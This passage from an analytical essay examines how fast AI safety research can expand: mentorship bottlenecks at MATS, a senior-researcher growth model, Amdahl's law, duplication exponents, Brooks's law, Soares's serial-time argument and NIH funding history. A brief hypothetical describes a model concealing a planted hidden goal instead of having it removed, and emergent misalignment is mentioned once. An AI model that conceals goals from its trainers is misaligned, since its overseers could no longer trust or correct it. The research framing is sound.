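Other objections concerned the founders, who have to keep deciding which research questions matter, usually without a mentor or clear signs that they have chosen badly. A safety charity also lacks the customer feedback that an ordinary start-up gets, and hears mostly from funders, AI companies and its own social circle. One experienced commenter could think of almost no successful group that had lacked a seasoned co-founder, although another wondered whether Apollo was an exception. Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but could do so without publishing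 original research first.

Several critics said that a new organisation is worth most when it takes on a problem everyone else has neglected, and that a fifth company testing models or a fourth interpretability lab adds little. This complaint is awkward for anyone hoping to expand a successful agenda, because expansion would look roughly like more groups doing similar work. If such groups do add little, the original team has to do most of the growing itself, and the speed of expansion depends on how fast it can hire. Hobbhahn was more hopeful about groups doing similar work, and thought a young one could reasonably spend its first year replicating or extending other people's research while developing its own ideas.

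Resolution will be an unusually large test of some of these claims. Its founder has long experience, and it is the sort of new organisation Kidd wanted more of. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates its creation to June 2026, about a month before it announced its grant. Of the $160m, $108m is guaranteed. Coefficient Giving will release the other $52m depending on how much computing power Resolution needs and whether it manages to hire.

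## Training and supervising new researchers

Funding a larger team does little good if nobody has time to supervise the people hired. Most newcomers to AI safety research start in a fellowship, where they work for some months under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises them closely enough to correct their choices. The length of the staffing stage depends on the number of mentors, how many newcomers each can take on, and how long newcomers need before they can supervise others.

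### What a mentor does each week

MATS takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its 2026 job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor for 12 weeks, with messages between meetings, according to the program's *Frequently asked questions*.

The mentor starts by finding the fellow a good problem. According to MATS's description for applicants, mentors from Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions. One mentor at Google DeepMind offers about five projects to choose from. After that, mentors and fellows usually meet weekly for up to an hour. The mentor questions the design of the experiments, suggests improvements and helps decide what to run next. Between meetings, the fellows write code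 and compare results with one another, on some projects every day. Most mentors expect them to settle the small details alone.

In those weekly conversations, newcomers also pick up research taste, the ability to choose questions and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *My research process* that taste is mostly learned, but slowly, because the feedback is slow. A researcher may find out within days whether an experiment was well designed but can need months to find out whether the idea behind it was good, so someone who finishes three projects a year gets only three lessons a year in choosing them.

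A mentor can give an opinion on an idea before anyone has spent four months on it. Nanda advises newcomers to predict what their mentor will say about a choice, and to work out why whenever the answer surprises them. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, suggests listing ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each one. A rating is a worse guide than carrying out the idea, but a newcomer can collect far more ratings than results. Nanda adds that research taste often transfers poorly from other fields, so even an accomplished physicist may have to relearn much of it.

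A mentor who has ten hours a week for supervision can give three newcomers more than three hours each, but ten newcomers only one hour each. With less time, the mentor knows less about each project and catches mistakes later. If a fellow chooses a flawed measure in week two and the mentor points it out in week three, the fellow loses a week, but if the mentor doesn't notice until week nine, most of the fellowship is over.

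Some evidence on crowding comes from academic science. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) used records of who trained whom and what they later published. Researchers from large groups did better than those from small groups if they stayed in academia, but fewer of them stayed. People with more productive mentors were also more likely to leave. Large groups may attract students with other options, so this doesn't prove that crowding drove anyone out. Still, a field that needs future mentors has to consider how many researchers stay, as well as how well they do.

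### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Let each senior researcher supervise k juniors. After t years, a share p of the juniors have become seniors who can supervise others, and a share q of the original seniors have left. Every t years, the number of seniors therefore multiplies by

1 + kp − q.

In an illustrative case, each senior researcher supervises three juniors (k = 3), and over three years (t = 3), 30% of juniors become seniors (p = 0.3) and 20% of seniors leave (q = 0.2). A field that starts with 100 seniors then loses 20 and gains 90 from their 300 juniors, which makes 170. At that rate, the number of seniors grows about 19% a year, doubling in 3.9 years and increasing tenfold in 13. This is a little slower than the field's recent growth in headcount.

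None of these inputs was measured, but three juniors per senior is close to the ratio at MATS. MATS reports that the median fellow in its winter 2024–25 programme shared a mentor with two others.

| Change to the illustrative inputs | Growth in seniors | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7 times in 3 years | 3.9 years | 13.0 years |
| four juniors per senior (k = 4) | 2.0 times in 3 years | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
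| 40% of juniors become seniors (p = 0.4) | 2.0 times in 3 years | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| half as many seniors leave (q = 0.1) | 1.8 times in 3 years | 3.5 years | 11.8 years |
| training takes half as long (t = 1.5) | 1.7 times in 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 6.5 years |

Funders and managers can influence all four inputs to some extent. They can raise k by hiring people to take over part of the mentor's job, raise p by choosing juniors more carefully or supporting them for longer, and lower q with better pay and longer grants. Halving t halves both the doubling time and the tenfold time, which makes it the most valuable change in the table. It is probably also the hardest to make, because t depends on how long research projects take to succeed or fail.

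The number of junior researchers each senior supervises also affects the share who become seniors themselves. If seniors take on five juniors instead of three, and that share falls from 30% to 18% as a result, each senior still produces an average of 0.9 new seniors.

The model's results are more discouraging for a single agenda. A seed team of three seniors and nine juniors that wanted to grow to ten seniors and thirty juniors would need nearly seven years to train its own seniors. The eight-month staffing stage in the earlier example is possible only if the team can recruit seniors who are ready now, either from other agendas or from outside the field. Somebody must therefore have trained those seniors before anyone knew which agenda would need them.

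### What employers look for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The main problem they described was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. An employer with this shortage can't spare anyone to train a recruit, so it turns away people who would be good after a year's help and hires those who need hardly any. A poor hire makes the shortage worse, because managing that person takes up the time of the same few senior researchers.

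Ryan Kidd of MATS gave a similar account in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the start of 2026. He said that fast-growing teams mainly ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year, and one person there had 18 people reporting to them. Nobody can train 18 beginners at once, so a team like that can keep growing only if most of its recruits already work independently and some will soon lead teams themselves.

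According to the MATS interviews, employers also give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, than to degrees, interviews or even publications. Such references may be less informative than employers think. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data, compared 86 fellows. Those with a reference from an AI safety organisation got an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 from their mentors, against 7.31 for the rest. Among the 59 fellows who also had scores from a central review of applications, taking the reference into account did not improve predictions of the mentors' ratings. The sample is small, and all the fellows had already passed a demanding selection process. But relying heavily on references shuts out capable people who have never met the right referee, perhaps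 for little benefit.

Some interviewees thought that a three-month project was often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only works well under close supervision. Others suggested trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce little research. Four weeks is long enough to see whether someone writes good code and fits in with a team, but not whether they choose good projects, since the first project would barely have started.

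MATS presents these findings as impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. One person conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS also promotes itself, at least to donors, as a supplier of trained researchers with trusted references, so it has an interest in this account of the market. However, the report also includes a finding that doesn't fit this account, which is that some large organisations had senior staff with time to supervise more people but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

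### Thousands of fellows and some empty places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published writing on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, give the same figure for some 20 fellowships. According to the review author's own unpublished research, many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer fellows than they have room for. The review includes a warning that its author had been in the field for four months.

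A shortage of mentors alone does not easily explain unfilled places in training programmes. When a programme has a mentor, a desk and a stipend ready but leaves the place empty, it has failed to find anyone suitable among hundreds or thousands of applicants. Adding another mentor with the same standards would create another place that the programme could not fill.

MATS has had plenty of willing mentors. It received 87 mentor applications for its winter 2024–25 programme and 115 for the following summer. The winter applicants asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take 80. Twelve advisers rated these applicants, and MATS accepted 38, mostly those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. Some of the 38 then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and the programme ended up with 77 fellows even after turning to its waiting list of mentors. Its 2026 job advertisement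 lists money, office space, housing and research managers as limits on its size, so for MATS at least, a shortage of willing mentors is not the constraint.

Few applicants seem able to do good work with only an hour or two of a trusted mentor's time each week. A mentor may leave a place empty rather than take a fellow who needs five hours, because the extra time would come out of the other fellows' share or the mentor's own research. In that case, supervision is still scarce, and the result is a very high bar for applicants. Giving each fellow more hours would help much more than adding mentors who each offer one hour a week.

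Programmes may also reject suitable people because they can't recognise them. An unsigned analysis by MATS (2026) found that applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how well they performed. Any test looks less predictive than it is when mentors rate only the people who were admitted. Even so, luck probably plays a large part in who gets in near the cut-off.

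It would therefore help if programmes shared information about applicants they nearly accepted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and mentors put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Programmes with empty places could presumably have taken some of those 63. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes share a database of strong applicants who narrowly missed out, and let them go straight to the second round of other programmes' selection.

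Fellowships don't use much mentor time. If 2,250 fellows each met a mentor for one hour a week for 12 weeks, the total would be 27,000 hours, about what 15 people work in a year. Former fellows need more mentor time once they take jobs, because someone has to correct their choices for another year or two.

### Where fellows go

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work on AI safety and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. 446 people had taken part when it published these figures.

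An earlier survey shows how much such percentages can depend on who replies. According to Richards's summary, 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of MATS's first four programmes, responded in 2024. Of these, 78% said they worked on alignment, including 29% who described themselves as independent researchers, a description that can cover anyone from people with funded projects to people between jobs. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Alumni who work on alignment are probably more willing to reply, so the true share is likely to be somewhat below 78%.

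Chris Clay, who looked through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, also found that around 80% worked in AI safety. About a third of the profiles came from MATS. Clay made the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of AI safety work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that short or remote programmes may do worse.

The 80% figure can't hold for all of this year's fellows. It would mean that 1,600 to 2,000 people joined the field in one year, more than the roughly 1,100 counted in the whole field in 2025. At its recent growth rate, the field would have jobs for fewer than 300 of them. The 2025 headcount may well be too low, some people do several fellowships, and others take part alongside a job or degree. But even if the field were three times as large as that headcount, it would add only about 800 jobs a year. Most 2026 fellows probably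 won't find full-time work in AI safety soon.

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it does not show how much the training helped. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) says that the necessary skills usually take years to develop. MATS, then a ten-week programme, therefore relied heavily on picking applicants who were already 90% of the way to having those skills. Many of them would have entered the field anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

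MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from people who had done well. Asked what had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps a person get a job, but it adds to the field's capacity only if the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or left the post empty.

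The growth model depends more on the share of new researchers who become mentors than on the share who stay. The nearest evidence is from winter 2023–24, when MATS asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year. The mentors thought 77% could produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team, and 16% could found an organisation. Founding an organisation differs from supervising, but both require people to choose their own problems, and the mentors expected few fellows to be ready for that so soon.

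### Sharing the mentor's work

Research managers take over the parts of supervision that don't need a leading expert. At MATS, they meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress, help with plans and fix whatever is holding a project up. The mentor can then spend their hour on judgements of taste. If managers took on a third of the supervision, each senior in the growth model could handle 4.5 juniors instead of three, and the doubling time would fall from 3.9 years to 2.7, assuming juniors learn as much as before. The gain disappears if the share of juniors who become seniors drops from 30% to 20%.

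Alumni seem to get less from this support than from their mentors. In the 2025 survey, 13 people credited one-to-one help from MATS staff. But a manager can be worth hiring even if they are less valuable than a mentor, because many more people could do the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

It also lists research managers among the hardest people to find. In 2024, however, yams and colleagues reported that organisations often hired good managers with little background in AI safety. Kidd thinks these posts are hard to fill because employers want skilled people managers who also have research experience. Kairos and Constellation describe a wider shortage of organisers and managers. They report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract no more than five, despite hundreds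 of applications. They count about 300 fellowship places a year for these other roles and more than 2,000 for research. This imbalance looks like the easiest to correct, since people can learn to manage projects in many industries and the field could teach them the rest.

Longer placements give mentors more time to find out who can work independently. MATS lets fellows apply to stay for another 6 or 12 months if their mentor supports them, and it accepts about 80% of those who apply. MATS found that 75% of the 36 people in its 2024 extension published their results in some form and that 61% worked full-time on AI safety within five months. Mentors had already judged these people worth keeping, so much of that success may be due to selection. But someone who stays for an extra year occupies a mentor for about five times as long as an ordinary fellow does. If mentor time is fixed, the field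 would be training fewer people more thoroughly, which is worthwhile if it wants more mentors but not if it mainly needs more people to do research.

### Working without a mentor

Boyd Kane, who wrote about the low acceptance rates shortly before starting at MATS, proposed a system that wouldn't need mentors. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, organisations would attach cash prizes, and anyone could try to win them. Kane argued that the amount of research would then be limited by money rather than supervision, and that newcomers could judge from the size of a prize which questions experts thought worth months of work. Open-source software and computer security already use bounties this way.

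Somebody has to judge bounty entries, and one MATS mentor replied that this takes so long that an hour spent mentoring would produce more research than an hour spent setting and marking bounties. Important research questions are also hard to state precisely enough to pay for the answer. Kane suggested a betting market on how often other researchers would cite the resulting paper, but citations take a year or more to arrive and favour people with connections. Another commenter said they couldn't afford to work unpaid for nine months for a prize that might go to somebody else.

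Bounties make the most sense for problems where a computer can score the answer, because anyone can compete and nobody has to read many weak papers. They would reveal people who already have good judgement, including some whom fellowships miss, but they would do little to teach it, since a newcomer who fails learns only that the entry didn't win.

### Recruiting people with experience

The growth model leaves out senior researchers who arrive from other fields. If 30 arrived over three years for every 100 already in the field, the doubling time would fall to three years. It would fall by the same amount if each senior took on a fourth junior.

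Fellowships suit experienced professionals badly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that few of them will leave a good job for a three-month programme that pays much less and guarantees nothing afterwards. MATS pays $1,600 a week, plus housing. The paper proposes inviting people with outstanding records to a short workshop, offering grants to those who want to change career, and then matching them with organisations or co-founders. An event called Praxis has tried the first step with champion debaters.

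The proposal supposes that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach an experienced person enough about AI safety. That may be true of a finance director or a head of communications, but it is much less plausible for a research mentor. Yams and colleagues reported that capable experimenters from other fields can need six months or more of further training, and that people who can originate new safety agendas are nearly impossible to recruit from outside. A commenter on the proposal defended the obstacles, arguing that a willingness to accept them shows commitment. Even so, experienced recruits could quickly take over management from mentors, and some technical specialists would be able to work independently sooner than a new graduate.

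### Moving researchers into capacity-building

Asya Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds capacity-building (roughly the same as field-building), thinks many researchers should move into this work. In the simplest version of her argument, a person who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety nearly doubles the good they do over their career. She believes many of the people larger technical and policy groups are now hiring could instead found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would achieve more by doing so.

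Bergal's main evidence that careers can be changed in this way is a 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60% named a programme funded by her team among the four strongest influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, at 25%. The survey shows that these programmes reached many of the people now in the field, but not how many would have entered it anyway. It also leaves out everyone who attended a university group and went on to do something else, and Bergal's team has a stake in the results because it funds the programmes.

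Whether a researcher should switch also depends on their current work. A senior researcher who stops supervising three juniors must enable at least three others to get equally good supervision to make up for the loss. Someone who runs a fellowship with a hundred mentors can easily do that. A senior researcher who leaves to recruit more undergraduates may not, because the recruits' applications would join thousands of others. Bergal's case is strongest for people who are better at organising than at research, and for programmes that produce managers and mentors. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that staff who could lead such an organisation should seriously consider it, but didn't know how many of them had the ability.

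One reply to Bergal is that newcomers will be ready too late. A commenter who expected AI systems to outperform top human experts by 2028 guessed that half of the people starting serious work on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with them as researchers. On this view, funders should already spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Kairos and Constellation also think that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. And if AI does the junior jobs, people will have fewer chances to gain the experience they need for senior ones.

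Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of becoming interested. She accepted that the objection partly applies to programmes aimed at schoolchildren. Others in the discussion said that much of the benefit of recruitment comes from policy and communication, where the objection is weaker. AI may also shorten the training. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that language models already let newcomers learn a field much faster than they could four years earlier. Newcomers can use the models to get a paper explained or code fixed immediately, but they still have to wait to find out whether a project was a good idea.

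The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. If dangerous AI is five years away on average, as in the earlier example, someone who needs one year to become useful has an 82% chance of doing so before it arrives, and someone who needs three years to become a mentor has a 55% chance. If the average is two years, the chances fall to 61% and 22%. A funder who expects the shorter timeline would do better to pay for research managers, keep existing mentors from leaving and help people who are within months of working independently.

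## Research steps that more people cannot shorten

Once an agenda has money and a supervised staff, extra people speed up only the work they can do in parallel. The rest is serial work, in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

In a hypothetical project, a team wants to know whether a new training method removes a model's hidden goal or only teaches the model to conceal it. The team must first define removal. If good behaviour in tests were enough, the method could pass while the goal survived, so the team can't design the experiment until it has a definition that distinguishes removal from concealment. It then plants hidden goals in several models, applies the method to each and measures what is left. If the method works on short tasks but fails on long ones, the team has to understand why before it can tell whether to change the method, the test or the definition.

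Suppose one researcher would need 50 weeks for this: 8 to settle the definition, 30 to build the models and run the experiments, and 12 to understand the results. Colleagues can share only the 30 weeks of building and experiments, by taking a few models each. Ten people would then finish in 23 weeks, and a hundred in a little over 20.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, for machines with several processors. If a share s of the work is serial, and n equal workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

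1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

In the example, 20 of the 50 weeks are serial, so s is 0.4. Ten people work 2.2 times as fast as one, and no team, however large, can work more than 2.5 times as fast as one person.

Most projects also need more than one round. Three rounds like this one require 60 weeks of serial work, so a team of any size would need over a year. The six months allowed for research in the earlier 24-month example would cover only one round.

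A bigger team can take on a bigger job instead, as John Gustafson pointed out about computers in 1988. A hundred people could test the method on ten times as many models in the 23 weeks that ten people need, which would make the result more trustworthy but would not produce it sooner.

### Duplicated effort

Amdahl's formula assumes that nobody wastes any work. But two teams may run the same experiment without knowing it, or pursue the same idea because it is fashionable. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". They usually model it by making the rate of progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, where λ is normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many people make progress 3.2 times as fast. The economist Charles Jones used this form in a 1995 model of economic growth, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff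 and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI research.

The best-known figure for λ, 3/4, is an assumption. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues showed that keeping up the steady doubling of chip density took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They set λ to 1 in their main calculations, which means no duplication, and checked that their conclusions held at 3/4. One reason for choosing 1 was that they measured effort by spending, which already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid recruits. They also wrote that economists had not agreed on the right value, and that one had considered values above 1, in case researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Later work, including *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), has used 3/4 anyway.

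Direct estimates are mostly lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published studies and found an average of about 0.2, which means that ten times the researchers would yield only 1.6 times the rate. They found some signs of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. Porter and Stern's estimates alone range from 0.20 to 0.85 across different versions of their model, all applied to the same group of countries.

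The estimates vary so much partly because historical data can't easily separate the effect of crowding from the effect of using up the easy discoveries, which also slows progress. β measures the strength of this second effect. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, researchers can determine only the ratio of λ to β from the data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, runs into this problem with data on AI progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the history of the American economy implies a β of 3.1 when λ is 1, and the report uses a β of 2.4 when λ is 3/4. The ratio is nearly the same, so both pairs of values describe the past about equally well. But if a funder suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by ten, the rate of progress would at first rise tenfold if λ is 1 and 5.6-fold if λ is 3/4.

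Bloom and colleagues add that λ may be lower in the short run. Doubling a field within a year would probably cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. Most of the estimates, however, come from countries or industries, measured by patents or productivity. A research agenda that grows from 12 people to 40 can avoid much duplication if they talk to each other. Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, which they applied to spending on AI safety, is within the published range, but that range is too wide to give it much support.

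A power law also implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. However many engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In Trammell's view, the available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, and better tools raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes together. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this limit, and says the limit has barely been studied.

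For the expansions AI safety funders have in mind, the choice of formula matters less than its inputs. Ten times as many people would speed up research by a factor of 2.2 under Amdahl's law with s at 0.4, and by 3.2 under the other formula with λ at 0.5. The two formulas give very different results only for enormous workforces, such as large populations of AI agents.

### When new people slow a project down

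In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, but the reasons behind it are sound. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already working on it. Larger teams also need more conversations, since a team of 5 has 10 possible pairs and a team of 20 has 190.

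Suppose five researchers are working on a project and five newcomers join. For three months the newcomers produce nothing, and teaching them takes up the time of two of the original five. After that, all ten work at full speed. If the project had six months left, it now finishes in 5.1 months, a small gain for twice the staff. If it had two months left, it now takes 3.1. Any project with less than 4.2 months left would finish sooner without the newcomers.

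Newcomers to research often need more than three months to become productive, because research taste is slow to learn. Brooks's law is a particular danger when a seed team gets its first promising result, because funders want the team to expand while the few people who understand the result are still following it up.

The law applies much less when newcomers work on something separate. A second team with its own experienced leader can repeat the result on other models and ask the first team a question once a week. This is a practical reason to have several groups doing similar work, which some critics of new organisations thought would add little. The law is also a reason to hire before the promising result arrives, when teaching takes less time away from important work.

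### Soares's argument about serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of theoretical work on alignment, has made the best-known case that AI safety is short of serial time, meaning time for research steps that must happen one after another. He made it in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), replying to researchers who defended work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps alignment even more.

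Soares asked readers to suppose that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which adding people cannot shorten. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because it leaves only 24 years to finish the 25-year chains.

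Only a tenth of the labour in this example is serial. Because the four chains can run alongside one another, an unlimited workforce would finish 40 times as fast as one person, but it would still take 25 years. The length of the longest chain therefore matters more for meeting a deadline than the serial share of the work.

The numbers are invented, but Soares bases his expectation of long chains on the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry seem to have needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and it may take a new generation, trained in those ideas but less attached to them, to find better ones. A field that had to go through this three times would be in trouble with five years left, however many people joined it. Soares did think that some alignment work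 can be divided among many people, such as using good interpretability tools to study how an AI thinks.

In another post, Soares argued that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", because each new person with a promising vision tends to start in a new direction and does little to speed up the others. He had tried and failed to get several research leaders to work in the same direction. Assistants and operational support might make one of these leaders twice as fast.

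Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that work on AI capabilities is easier to divide among many people than safety work. He thought safe AI would need a deep mathematical theory, while developers could cobble together unsafe AI from many pieces and brute computing power, so slower economic growth might improve the chances of safe AI. Modern AI has come largely from scale and many separate improvements. But capabilities researchers also have to wait for training runs to finish and for one another's results, so the difference is one of degree.

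### Replies to Soares

Most of Soares's opponents deny that alignment will need a theory of that kind. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that deep learning has progressed through experiment, often with crude tricks, and predicts that alignment will too. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* says much alignment research looks like normal science. A commenter on Soares's post noted that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineers have often sped up in wartime. Another thought that practical know-how without a theory might be enough to align systems around human level, which could then help align the next ones. According to an answer on the forum page *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also appears to reject the idea that safety work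 is harder to divide among researchers than other AI work.

Events since 2022 partly support these critics. After the first report of emergent misalignment, many teams could run follow-up experiments without waiting for one another. The UK AI Security Institute could fund 60 projects at once. Each team has a real model to experiment on, so it can test an idea without first agreeing with everyone else about what minds or goals are.

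Even if many experiments can run at once, the chain of steps that must happen in order may still be long. Dozens of teams may measure the same surprising effect in slightly different ways while they all wait for someone to explain it. A defender of Soares answered the wartime example by saying that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could work on it once someone had found the right framework. This seems right for oversight of systems much more capable than people, but too pessimistic for tools that monitor today's models. Waiting for the framework is also somewhat circular, because researchers often learn from quick experiments that their concepts are wrong.

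Other replies accept that researchers don't stack, but see less harm in it. If nobody knows which approach leads to a solution or how long each would take, it makes sense for researchers to spread out across many. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of succeeding within five years, independently of the rest. With ten approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But if every approach would take 30 years, as in Soares's gloomier picture, none would succeed within five, however many were tried.

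It is also generous to assume that the ten approaches are independent. Researchers who read the same papers tend to share blind spots, and a mistaken assumption common to all ten approaches would make them all fail. Still, the argument for trying many approaches is the best reply to Soares, and it is close to the original argument for seeding many agendas. It helps less with expansion, because by then the funder has picked an agenda and the question is how fast its researchers can get through the remaining steps.

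### Which kinds of safety work divide well

Running existing evaluations is about the easiest safety work to divide among people. An evaluation is a fixed set of tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and one person can run it on one model while a colleague runs it on another. The part that more people cannot speed up is mostly deciding what the scores mean. Designing a new evaluation is harder to divide, because somebody has to decide what it should measure.

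Experiments on training methods can be sped up only in part. A team with enough computing power can try fifty variants at once, and a wide search sometimes replaces several rounds of trial and error. But adding people does not shorten a three-week training run. Trammell notes that more computing power allows more runs side by side, while shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips.

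Interpretability work varies in how easily researchers can divide it among themselves. They can divide the work of applying a known kind of probe to a new safety problem about as well as they can divide an evaluation. Working out what to look for inside a model is much more serial. One commenter on Soares's post observed this about the early search for ways to interpret transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

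The theory of oversight is the hardest of these to divide among researchers. It concerns how people could supervise an AI whose work they can't check directly. A theorist proposes definitions, tries to prove that some procedure is safe under them, finds a counterexample and revises the definitions. A second theorist can look for errors or try other definitions, but can't make much progress on a theorem whose assumptions keep changing.

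The serial shares below are guesses, put through Amdahl's formula to show how much they matter.

| Kind of work | Serial share | Speed-up from ten people | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing evaluations | 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 |
| Training-method experiments | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| New interpretability methods | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Theory of oversight | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An agenda can move up this table as it matures. For example, once theorists settle on an oversight procedure, dozens of engineers can test it on different tasks. AI agents that think faster than people might also shorten the serial steps.

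### Which agendas need an early start

Imagine two agendas that each need 12 person-years of research. The work on one divides so well that 24 people could finish in six months. The other consists of a three-year chain that keeps four people busy throughout, and more staff wouldn't help. As before, the signal that an agenda is promising comes in year 2 and dangerous AI is five years away on average. Leaving out the time for funding, staffing and adoption, the chances of finishing before it arrives are:

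| | Four people start now | Wait for the signal, then staff fully |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible agenda | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Serial agenda | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Waiting is better for the divisible agenda, even before counting the money saved on agendas that turn out badly. It requires 24 people to be available in year 2, and transferable capacity is meant to provide them. Later spending cannot make up for the two years that the serial agenda loses by waiting.

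Funders should therefore judge a seed grant differently when an agenda's steps must be done in order. A seed grant for evaluation work is mainly for finding out whether the agenda deserves more money, but one for theoretical work also pays for the first steps of a sequence that somebody will have to complete anyway. Four good theorists working for three years cost little by 2026 standards. But theoretical work often gives no clear sign of whether it is succeeding until most of the steps are done, so the funder has to keep paying on the strength of expert opinion, and some of the theorists will be working from concepts that turn out to be wrong.

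The case for starting early is strongest when the serial steps take a few years in total. If alignment needs 25 more years of serial work and dangerous AI is five years away on average, starting today gives less than a 1% chance of finishing in time. More time would help in that case, which is why Soares objected so strongly to research that brings dangerous AI closer.

Some steps also have to wait for better AI. A commenter on Soares's post gave the example of image recognition, where researchers could make little sense of what small, shallow networks had learned but could mostly interpret the features of deeper ones trained on richer pictures. Starting earlier on the shallow networks would have gained them little. A team that wants to study a behaviour found only in more capable models can prepare its tools and tests in advance, but can't run the experiment until such a model exists.

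## How fast other sciences have expanded

Amdahl's law and competing models predict how much faster a larger team could work, but their inputs are mostly guesses. Governments have expanded several sciences quickly, and economists have studied what the extra funding produced. The best-documented case is American medical research around the year 2000.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, spent about $14bn in 1998 and $27bn in 2003. Its supporters in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Adjusted for consumer prices, funding rose by 76% in those five years, compared with 40% in the previous decade. Funding then stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the episode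 because many people expected Congress to do the same for the physical sciences.

University scientists who run their own labs depend heavily on a type of NIH grant called an R01. These are Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for new R01 projects, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
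| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

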